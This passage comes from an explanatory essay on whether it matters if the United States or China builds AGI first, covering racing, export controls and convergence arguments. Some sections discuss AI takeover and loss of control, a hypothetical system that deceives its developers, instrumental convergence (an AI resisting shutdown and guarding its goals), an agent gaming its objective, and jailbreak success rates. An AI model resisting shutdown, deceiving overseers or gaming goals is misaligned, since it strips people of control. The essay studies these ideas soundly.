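# Does it matter which country develops AGI first? National winners, convergence and the dangers of racing

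## The question and how it arose

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. People in AI policy and ethics disagree about whether it matters which country develops AGI first, and in practice the dispute is about the United States and China. Many American officials and company leaders believe that the first country to build AGI will shape the world's future, and so the United States must win. Others argue that AGI would be much the same whichever country built it, or that trying to win is more dangerous than losing.

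One way to test the American view is to ask how its holders would convince an open-minded Chinese citizen that the United States should develop AGI first. This person might have grown up in a village without electricity, now work as a software engineer, and believe that the Chinese government has done more for its citizens over the past thirty years than the American government has done for its own. They might also expect a state that still professes communism to provide for workers displaced by machines. Someone who prefers the United States can accept that convergent factors, which shape AI development in any country, may make the origin of AGI less important, and that focusing on origin may itself cause a dangerous race. They can still consistently judge the United States the better choice because of China's record before 1979, the one-child policy and the treatment of the Uyghurs.

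People who are citizens of neither the United States nor China also have a stake, and they make up nearly four-fifths of humanity. In April 2025, Tomás B. raised their case on the forum LessWrong in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party and USG is the US government). Tomás B. asked what it would mean for an AGI to follow "Democracy" or "Marxism with Chinese characteristics", and what life a non-citizen could expect under either.

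### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary in strictness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) requires an AI to perform as well as the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires this on all cognitive tasks, along with the ability to pursue complex goals autonomously over long periods. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or field mice.

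The step from AGI to superintelligence may be short. AI systems that can do AI research could help build better systems, which would do the research better still, and so on. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. If it ran fast, an initial lead of a few months could grow into an enormous difference in ability. But it might run slowly. Sceptics point out that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything.

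The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. Sam Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, published by the Lowy Institute, quotes a letter by Dan Wang, who writes on Chinese technology, on how a superintelligence might provide such a lead. It might cripple an adversary's military command by cyberattack, or improve itself until its owner's scientific lead became insurmountable. Wang doubts that either would happen quickly enough to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a broader mechanism, in which AGI automates most labour, economic and technological progress speeds up, and the resulting superiority leads to military superiority.

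An AI system is aligned if it acts as its developers or users intend. This is a narrower property than the word suggests, since an aligned system serves its owner, who may want something terrible. Which country builds AGI first matters mostly if AGI can be aligned, because otherwise that country cannot direct it. In the extreme case, called loss of control, humans can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems, and the winning country's citizens would suffer along with everyone else.

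Racing means putting speed ahead of other aims in order to reach AGI before a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer that a racing country will prioritize avoiding any rule or voluntary restraint that would slow its own most advanced AI work, and slowing its competitors. A government can spend heavily on AI without racing in this sense. They add that a race needs a goal at which it ends, which is why people don't speak of a "GDP race". A decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal. Without one, the losers can eventually catch up, so losing is much less frightening.

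### Three questions that are often run together

Arguments about which country should develop AGI first tend to mix three separate questions: whether a country gains by being first, whether the world gains if that country is first, and whether trying to be first is wise.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish national interests from the world's interest. An American government might reasonably want AGI first because a rival's dominance would threaten American security, and a Chinese government could reason the same way. Neither argument gives the rest of humanity a reason to care which of them succeeds. That requires the further claim that one country would use its power much better than the other, for example because a liberal democracy would be less likely to impose its will on everyone else.

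Whether trying to win is wise is a question about an action and its costs, and a preference between winners does not settle it. Some invented numbers make this concrete. Suppose that a safe American victory is worth 100 and a safe Chinese victory 60, and that loss of control is worth nothing. Without racing, the United States has a 60% chance of being first, and the chance of losing control is 10% whoever is first. Racing raises the American chance to 80% and the chance of losing control to 20%. The expected values are:

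- without racing, 0.9 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60) = 75.6;
- with racing, 0.8 × (0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60) = 73.6.

In this example, someone who prefers an American victory should still not want the United States to race. If a Chinese victory is worth only 20, the two figures become 61.2 without racing and 67.2 with it, so racing becomes the better choice, as it does for any value below 50. Real estimates of these quantities are far less certain than the example implies, but it shows why people who agree about China can disagree about racing. They may differ on how much danger racing adds, or on how much it improves the odds of winning. The calculation also assumes that China's behaviour stays the same. If American racing leads China to race as well, the danger rises but the American chance of winning may hardly improve.

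The question refers to countries, but private companies build the leading American systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that the holder of a decisive strategic advantage could be a company as easily as a state. It could also be a small group inside either. In the discussion under the post by Tomás B. (2025), a commenter called sanyer argued that whichever group controlled a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in its own country, and that this would undermine the checks and balances that democracy depends on. Another commenter, Afterimage, expected governments to take over company projects as the technology neared that point, and argued that if a private firm had built the first atomic bomb, it would have had no say in how the bomb was used.

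The two predictions lead to different winners, a company's leadership in one and a sitting president in the other. They also weaken any argument that a country's AGI would be better simply because its political system is better. Erich Grunewald, in the same discussion, preferred American development partly because voters, courts and a free press can restrain those in power. This is an advantage during development, but it lasts afterwards only if those institutions can still restrain whoever controls the system.

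### The race in American policy

American officials began to call for a race to AGI, by that name, in November 2024. Congress had created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members voted to approve, highlighted its ten most important recommendations. The first was that Congress fund a programme dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI and modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that produced the atomic bomb.

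The commission named two measures. One would give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority, with funding, to pay leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies to advance the goal. The other would give items that the AI industry needs a "DX" rating, and the project would then have priority in the federal system for allocating defence supplies. Neither measure concerns alignment. The commission's definition of AGI is unusually demanding. It begins with systems as good as humans in every cognitive domain and ends with systems that surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. Although the programme was to be national, its main contractors would have been private firms.

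The proposal fitted the mood in Washington. Introducing an interview with two of the commissioners that February, Axios (2025) described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new Trump administration intended to regulate AI much. Company leaders made similar arguments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum record that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both linked a more democratic world to democratic countries reaching AGI first. They also record that OpenAI opposed some rules on copyrighted material because they would hurt America's chances against China.

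In July 2025 the US government made the race its official frame for AI policy. *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025) announced a plan titled "Winning the Race", with more than 90 federal actions to speed up innovation, expand infrastructure, and lead in international diplomacy and security. The plan's introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprints with its researchers' comments in *Noteworthy* (2025), says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. According to The Hill, outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the intensity of the race or the importance of winning it.

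The commission wanted AGI itself, but *America's AI Action Plan* describes a different prize. Its introduction says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits, and the plan accordingly calls for spreading American systems, hardware and standards around the world. This is a contest for market share and influence, with no obvious end. A country could lead it for decades without dominating anyone, or could lose ground and recover. Arguments for urgency that depend on a decisive strategic advantage do not automatically apply to it.

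President Trump made a simpler and broader argument in September 2026. On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. The next day, Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way because "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that he conceded the government could "put guardrails" on the technology but said that "negative forces" were raising dangers that would not happen. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also said winning would itself help to address the risks.

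Trump went further on 14 September, in a post that Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the AI companies. If he is right about that power, the White House would have at least as much control over an American AGI as the company that built it. He repeated the slogan on 21 September and then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China*, a scholar of international relations replied that unregulated AI now threatens American security more than a Chinese surge would, and that slowing American development would slow China's too.

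Trump's slogan combines the three questions. He asserts that the winner gains and uses this as a reason to reject a slowdown, without saying what winning consists of or how much danger the effort to win adds. He tries to fill this gap by claiming that victory would reduce the risks. That could be true if a secure lead allowed a country to be careful, but victory would not prevent harm that occurs before anyone has won.

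Meanwhile, concern in Congress had shifted toward dependence on Chinese products. In a joint report in November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American carriers bought for years and that Washington later paid billions to remove. The committee found that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were already widely used across the American economy. It also concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

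American developers currently lead. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* reports that the U.S.-China commission still sees a significant gap in computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions. Chinese developers are close behind, with open-weight models that the House Homeland Security Committee describes as performing near the frontier.

### Where the positions part

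Three positions have formed in response to this policy. Advocates of a national winner hold that AGI will confer lasting power and that a democracy, usually the United States, must therefore obtain it first. The convergence argument is the claim that common causes, such as shared training methods and the pressures on anyone who holds great power, make the outcome of AGI similar whichever country builds it first. Opponents of racing hold that the effort to win raises the chance of war or loss of control by more than any victory could justify. A person can accept parts of all three, as the imagined reply to the Chinese citizen does, but they conflict on five points:

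1. Whether being first would give lasting power, or only a short lead that rivals soon close.
2. Whether AI systems carry the values of the country that builds them.
3. Whether the winning government would use AGI better than its rival, for its own citizens and for everyone else.
4. Whether racing lowers safety, and by how much.
5. Whether rivals are in fact racing to AGI, and whether they could agree to stop.

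## The case for securing a national winner

Advocates of a national winner seldom set out their argument in full, and one of the clearest statements of it comes from opponents. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct four premises:

1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
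4. Some other actor is racing to AGI, or is likely to.

The first premise makes the case urgent, because a government that expected AGI in 2080 would have little reason to hurry now. The third premise usually rests on the fear that an authoritarian state would dominate the world permanently and abolish free elections, though dominance by any hostile state would be enough of a threat to support it. If the fourth premise is false, a country that wants AGI first does not need to hurry.

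Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the resulting problem with invented payoffs. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact values. In each cell, the first number is country A's payoff and the second is country B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The zero for a country that holds back alone follows from the second and third premises. The 2 for a race on both sides reflects a further belief that such a race is bad but still better than losing. Someone who expects the race to end in catastrophe would replace the 2 with a lower number, and if that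 number were below zero, a country whose rival was racing would do better to hold back.

Many advocates accept that AGI could be dangerous but disagree that everyone should therefore wait. Researchers may learn how to align AI mostly by studying the most capable systems available, and may later use such systems to do the research. If so, slowing AI development would slow the work of making it safe. Waiting would also postpone the benefits of AGI, such as cures for diseases.

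### Why a lead of a year or two might be decisive

Much of the current argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that superintelligence would give its holders complete dominance over everyone else, and that the United States must therefore have it first.

Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 troops and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

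A lead of a few years can amount to decades only if AI greatly speeds up research. He imagines billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the old pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 or 30 years of earlier progress, which was the coalition's lead over Iraq. At the old pace, a rival could make up for a two- or three-year lead with other strengths. The second premise therefore depends heavily on how much research accelerates and how quickly factories can turn new designs into weapons.

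Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could probably defeat even China's nuclear weapons, which would otherwise deter attack by a much stronger country. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads before launch, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. This is the most speculative part of the essay. An attacker would need to be nearly certain of success, because a single missed submarine could destroy several of its cities. But Aschenbrenner also argues that if an intelligence explosion is fast, a lead of only months might be enough to defeat an opponent, perhaps by shutting down its forces through hacking.

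In 2024 he rated Chinese models as, at best, equal to those of second-tier American companies. He nevertheless thought China had a clear way to compete. It could make good enough chips, steal the key algorithms from American companies whose security was poor, and build power stations much faster than the United States. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He wrote of what would happen "if and when" China's leaders grasped the importance of AGI, and advised Americans to assume that they would, but he did not claim that China was already racing. His version of the fourth premise is therefore a forecast, and partly a precaution.

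Aschenbrenner fears victory by a dictatorship because its rule might never end. Past dictators needed soldiers and police, who could refuse orders or rebel. A robotic army could obey one leader perfectly, and AI could examine every citizen for signs of dissent. The result would be lock-in, a state in which one group's power or values become practically impossible to reverse. He says he favours democracy because he does not know which values are right and a free society can discover and correct its mistakes, not simply because "our values are better".

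This is a better argument for the imagined Chinese citizen than an appeal to American virtue, because they can accept it without believing that Americans are better people. But an obedient robotic army would remove that restraint on an American president as well as a Chinese one.

Aschenbrenner also argues against seeking a treaty first. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. If a few months' lead in AGI were decisive, a country could break a treaty and win the race with one crash programme. He would therefore have the United States secure its victory and then offer China a deal. The United States would agree not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of AGI, in exchange for rules against proliferation.

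### A coalition instead of a single country

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a winner broader than a single country: a coalition of democracies. He wants the coalition to be the first to have AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", or at least to have a clear advantage for a time.

*The Hopium Wars* (2024), a critical reply by the physicist Max Tegmark, quotes Amodei's central passage. The coalition would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, and it would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As the coalition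 grew, its adversaries would become more isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain than competing. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell.

Under the proposal, people outside the United States and China could share in the gains without waiting for an American victory, which is more than Aschenbrenner's essay offers them. But their share would depend on their support for the coalition's strategy.

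Amodei also wants more from the losing side than Aschenbrenner does. In *Some extracts from Dario Amodei's 2024 essay, "Machines of Loving Grace"* (North, 2025), he writes that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, both to avoid being overpowered and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He suggests that democracies might provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block, and thinks there is a good chance that free information undermines authoritarian rule. Aschenbrenner would promise China's rulers noninterference. Under Amodei's plan they might lose power, so they would have much more reason to resist it and to build AGI themselves before the coalition could carry it out.

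Tegmark's objection is that "scaling quickly" simply means racing, and that China would respond by doing the same.

### Chips and export controls

Amodei's coalition was a long-term vision, but the American government was already denying China chips, having introduced sweeping export controls in October 2022. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical article in the Cairo Review, describes the controls as the defensive half of a policy whose offensive half was helping American companies pursue AGI.

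In January 2025 Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong export controls in a Wall Street Journal article, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American systems on some tasks, apparently at much lower cost. Many people concluded that the controls had failed.

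In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei replied that cheaper training makes chips more important. AI systems improve fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power to train them. He supposes, for illustration, that a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If a new technique halves the cost of each level, developers spend the same money or more and get a more capable model. A country with ten times the chips therefore keeps its advantage after both sides adopt the technique.

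He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and thought it most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such AI. He doubted that this balance would be stable, because China could direct more of its talent and industry to military uses and so pull ahead. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. Their lead might be temporary, but it might last if AI helped to build better AI. He said the goal was to prevent military dominance, and that China should still receive the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

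Export controls widen a country's lead by slowing its rival, which doesn't directly reduce the time for safety work at home the way speeding up its own developers does. Someone could therefore support both strict controls and strict rules for American companies. But the rival may treat the controls as a hostile act and put more effort into its own programme.

Whether controls can work depends on enforcement. Amodei argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, some of which China could buy legally at the time. By 2026 federal prosecutors had charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. According to press reports, Alibaba and ByteDance also train their main models on restricted American chips in data centres in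 Southeast Asia, which is legal because the controls cover the sale of chips but not their remote use.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

These last cases come from Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the most developed recent statement of the position. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic released it on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to China and while Congress was debating chip exports. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies and would profit from the restrictions it recommends. This is a reason to check its claims, though it does not make them false.

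Anthropic argues that China has the talent, energy and data to match American companies but lacks computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. It says China has stayed close to the frontier by using American chips, obtained through smuggling or accessed in foreign data centres, and by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to transfer part of its ability. In February 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

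In the first scenario, the United States closes both channels and promotes its AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. When an American company releases a model with important new abilities, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. American AI runs most of the world economy, democracies set the rules, and the United States has more leverage in negotiations with Beijing.

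In the second scenario, the United States leaves the channels open or loosens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster across its economy and armed forces. Its hackers gain access to more critical infrastructure. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap systems that are good enough for much of the world, and Beijing gains influence over those markets.

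The lead of 12 to 24 months is a goal, which Anthropic says only "may be possible" to secure. It estimates that the American lead in May 2026 was "at least several months", but warns that such estimates are uncertain. That lead is close to the few months in the second scenario. Anthropic presents the task as protecting an existing advantage. This is fair for computing power, but its preferred scenario requires a much larger lead in model ability than the one it reports.

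Anthropic also departs from the four premises. It describes an "ongoing contest for advantage" in model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, rather than a race with a finish line. It still hopes for a lasting lead, because more computing power allows more experiments, which produce better algorithms, and AI increasingly does this research itself. Anthropic's case could still hold if AGI gave its holder only a large and useful edge, but avoiding a loss would then justify less risk.

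Anthropic's clearest example of an advantage is Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026. The developers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

### How a lead could buy time for safety

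Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both argue that a large lead would make AI safer. This is their answer to people who worry more about losing control of AI than about China.

Suppose a country is a year ahead of its nearest rival when tests show that its newest system deceives its developers. If it stops for three months to find the cause while the rival continues, its lead shrinks to nine months. If it were only one month ahead, the same pause would leave it two months behind. If its leaders believe that the winner will dominate the loser, they will be tempted to continue without finding the cause, and the rival's leaders face the same temptation.

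A country could make AI development safer by using up part of its lead, which Aschenbrenner calls "cashing in." In his example, a country that paused for six months during an intelligence explosion would still be 18 months ahead if it had started with a two-year lead, but four months behind if its lead had been two months. A country could also use its lead without pausing, by moving computing power from making AI more capable to making it safer.

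Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain why the ability to hold back matters so much, although they use the point to argue against racing. Much safety research consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, and the results are of little use to a developer that cannot delay a system found to be dangerous.

Anthropic adds that close competition pushes companies to release models without enough testing and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that Chinese safety practices are worse. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. However, these figures concern misuse by people, so we can't infer from them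 which country would be better at controlling a superintelligence.

Above all, the argument assumes that the leader would use its lead to work on safety. It might instead pursue profits or military power, or try to extend the lead. In Anthropic's first scenario, the American lead is still growing in 2028, which suggests that nobody is using much of it to slow down. President Trump responded to the call for a slowdown in September 2026 by saying that the United States was ahead and should stay ahead.

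A national lead also does not give any one company time to spare. In Anthropic's first scenario, several American companies share the frontier. A company might be a year and a half ahead of China but only weeks ahead of another American company, so it would lose customers if it paused alone. The companies would all have to pause together, either by agreement or because the government made them.

The country's lead is also hard to measure and protect. Leaders who underestimate it will hurry unnecessarily, and those who overestimate it may pause for too long. Aschenbrenner himself warned that China could steal a finished model and erase the lead at once. A country that gains six months by neglecting safety and later spends them on safety may also end up no safer than before. The safety argument therefore supports slowing a rival better than it supports speeding up.

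### Ding's criticism

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how technologies spread, criticized Anthropic's paper about two weeks after its release. His ChinAI article, *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, compares the company to a church and questions seven of its assumptions.

Ding first objects to the deadline. In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic later gave 2028 as its date. Ding jokes that AGI has been two years away for as long as he has worked on AI governance. The change in dates doesn't clearly show a delay, however, because Anthropic expects transformative AI to "have arrived" by 2028, which is consistent with an arrival in 2027.

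Ding's more important objection is that armies and economies would be slow to adopt a system once it exists. Anthropic claims that a regime could put a new military capability into the field "in weeks, not years", but Ding studied the history of more than ten general-purpose technologies and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, and did so mainly through communication, transport and logistics. He gives a recent example from OpenAI, where three engineers built a product without writing any code by hand. They had to reorganize their work around supervising AI agents, and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. An entire army or economy would need much longer to make such changes.

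Ding also doubts that China would adopt AI faster than the United States. Chinese companies use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though China has strong domestic providers. And he rejects the idea that it's necessary to choose between an American and a Chinese AI ecosystem, since the American company Perplexity, for example, offers its subscribers a Chinese model.

If AI takes ten years or more to affect national power, the case for export controls is weaker, because China would have time to build its own chip industry and the controls would give it more reason to. Anthropic had already addressed part of this objection in its paper, arguing that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began and shows little sign of catching up. That answer is reasonable for 2028 but weaker for 2036, because China would have had longer to develop its industry.

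A reader who admires Ding's book replied under his post that Ding does not take seriously the prospect of AI improving massively in a short time, apart from one sentence on AI that improves itself. This seems partly right. The OpenAI example shows that organizations adapt slowly to AI that needs supervision, but AGI might need much less supervision. The speed of diffusion also depends on the task. A state's hackers can use a new model almost immediately, whereas a drone force needs factories and training. Ding's evidence is therefore a stronger argument against sudden military dominance than against Anthropic's worry about cyberattacks. He concedes that this worry has some validity, but says it is unclear whether Chinese law would require a company to share such a model with the state first.

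Ding is not convinced that a large American lead would improve safety. He cites a well-known model of AI races in which adding competitors sometimes reduces the danger. That finding is only indirect evidence, because it concerns the number of competitors and not the size of a lead. His stronger point is that stricter chip controls make cooperation with China harder, while Anthropic says it wants cooperation on safety. He allows that the controls might still be worthwhile, but thinks the company should acknowledge the tradeoff.

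### How the position has changed

Amodei's emphasis has shifted since 2024. In January 2026 he published "The Adolescence of Technology". According to The Decoder, its central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This adds a condition to the third premise, because a democracy that broke the rule would lose much of its claim to be the better winner. In its May paper, Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, although it expects them to go best when the United States has a large lead.

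In June, Amodei wrote about the slowness of government in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. By September he was asking the industry to slow down too. This is consistent with his support for an American lead, which was partly meant to provide time to slow down.

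## The case that origin matters little

The case for a national winner works only if the winner's identity makes a large difference to what follows. Supporters of the convergence argument give four reasons to doubt this:

1. Nobody may be able to control a superintelligence, and then it would not matter who had built it.
2. Developers everywhere use similar methods, so they may end up with similar systems.
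3. Rivals copy new technology, so a country that is first may not stay ahead for long.
4. Once AI does most of the work, any government will depend less on its people and may treat them worse.

Few people believe all four. Each describes a separate mechanism, and each depends on a condition that could turn out to be false.

### If nobody can control a superintelligence

Long-standing alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the most extreme version of this view. The central claim of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted by the University of Texas website Ethics Unwrapped, is that if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports that some scientists fear neither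 the United States nor China would win the race. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues that developers will probably build AGI before they know how to control it, and that both countries would then lose, whichever finished first. He adds that Amodei and Aschenbrenner also think such AI could take over, but that they, unlike him, expect to keep control.

People who think a superintelligence would be dangerous whatever its builders wanted usually point to instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out this idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a powerful robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play chess if someone turns it off, so it will try to prevent that. If someone changes its goal, it may play less chess,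 so it will protect its goal too. More computing power and energy would help it play better, and it has no reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Omohundro thought the same pressures would act on systems of any design, unless their designers deliberately counteracted them.

Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate goals, because these would improve their chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. Even a modest final goal might lead to unlimited demand for resources. An AI built to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check the count, and keep checking for as long as this didn't sacrifice anything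 else it cared about. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If so, we can't expect a superintelligence to become kind simply because it is clever.

Suppose that American developers try to build a superintelligence that protects democracy, Chinese developers try to build one that serves the Communist Party, and both fail. The American system ends up with the goal of calculating the digits of pi, and the Chinese one with the goal of counting grains of sand. Despite their different goals, both systems need resources that people are using and have a reason to stop people from turning them off, so humans would fare equally badly under either.

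Instrumental convergence makes origin irrelevant only if both groups of developers fail to give their systems the goals they choose, so that their intentions have no effect on the result. Bostrom himself pointed out that if designers can choose a system's goal, we can predict something about its behaviour from who builds it and what they want.

The mechanism itself is also disputed. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power would help agents achieve many goals, but argues that this does not establish that they would pursue it regardless of the consequences. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict a catastrophe, we would need to know that many AI systems would care so little about people that they would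 permanently disempower humanity to gain power. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments don't show this. Misalignment alone would not be enough, since a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous.

Some real systems have pursued the wrong goal in absurd ways. One agent, trained to minimize the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems and that language models understand instructions much better. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about superintelligence, because a model's answer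 about what it would do may differ from what it does when it acts on its own. But it suggests that we can't assume a future AI will interpret its instructions as crudely as the tomato agent did.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends instrumental convergence. He asks what we could predict about a rational agent if we knew nothing about its final goals. As a simplified example, suppose there are three possible outcomes, each equally likely to be the agent's favourite. If one choice keeps two of them open and another leads to the third, the agent will prefer the first choice with probability 2/3. If there are 100 outcomes and one choice keeps 99 of them open, the probability is 99%. But if there are four outcomes and each choice keeps two open, the probability is only 1/2, so we can't predict which choice the agent will prefer.

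Tarsney analyses sequences of choices whose results are uncertain. He proves that we cannot always rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals, and he concludes that instrumental convergence may often be a poor guide to behaviour. It is a better guide for an agent that has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, as a superintelligence might.

Tarsney treats the agent's goals as a random draw to represent complete ignorance. If two countries' systems get their goals by the same random draw, we should expect the same from both. Once developers can influence the draw, even imperfectly, it matters who they are and what they aim for.

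How much origin matters therefore depends on how likely humans are to lose control of AGI. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If alignment proves manageable, or a misaligned AI fails to take over, humans will remain in charge, and it will matter which humans they are.

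The country that develops AGI may also affect the chance of losing control of it, even though an uncontrolled AI has no nationality. In an online thread about risks to humanity's survival, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*, the original poster suggests that a government may at some point have to shut down profitable AI projects for everyone's sake, and would not bet on the United States to do so. One commenter replies that most people who fear a Chinese victory are worried about a less valuable future, not about a higher chance of AI takeover. Others point out that far more people work on controlling superintelligence in the United States than in China.

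### Similar methods, similar systems

AI from the two countries might also turn out much alike because developers build it in much the same way. Leading American and Chinese companies both train large neural networks based on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. They first train a model to predict text, much of it from the same public internet. They then adjust its behaviour with further training, using techniques that researchers in both countries publish. If the shared design, data and techniques largely determine how a system behaves, its country of origin will have little effect on that behaviour.

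Thorstad's reply to fears of misalignment could support the view that origin matters little. He expects systems trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge to understand why a crudely stated goal would be a mistake. Developers in both countries have such text, so their systems should share that understanding.

Timothy Chan, who grew up in Hong Kong and lives mainly in Britain, hopes that models pick up good enough values in the first stage of training, and that later training can't make those values much worse. He sees some evidence of this in current models but isn't confident about what it means. He accepts the odd consequence that further alignment research might be harmful, because it would help developers replace the models' values with their own.

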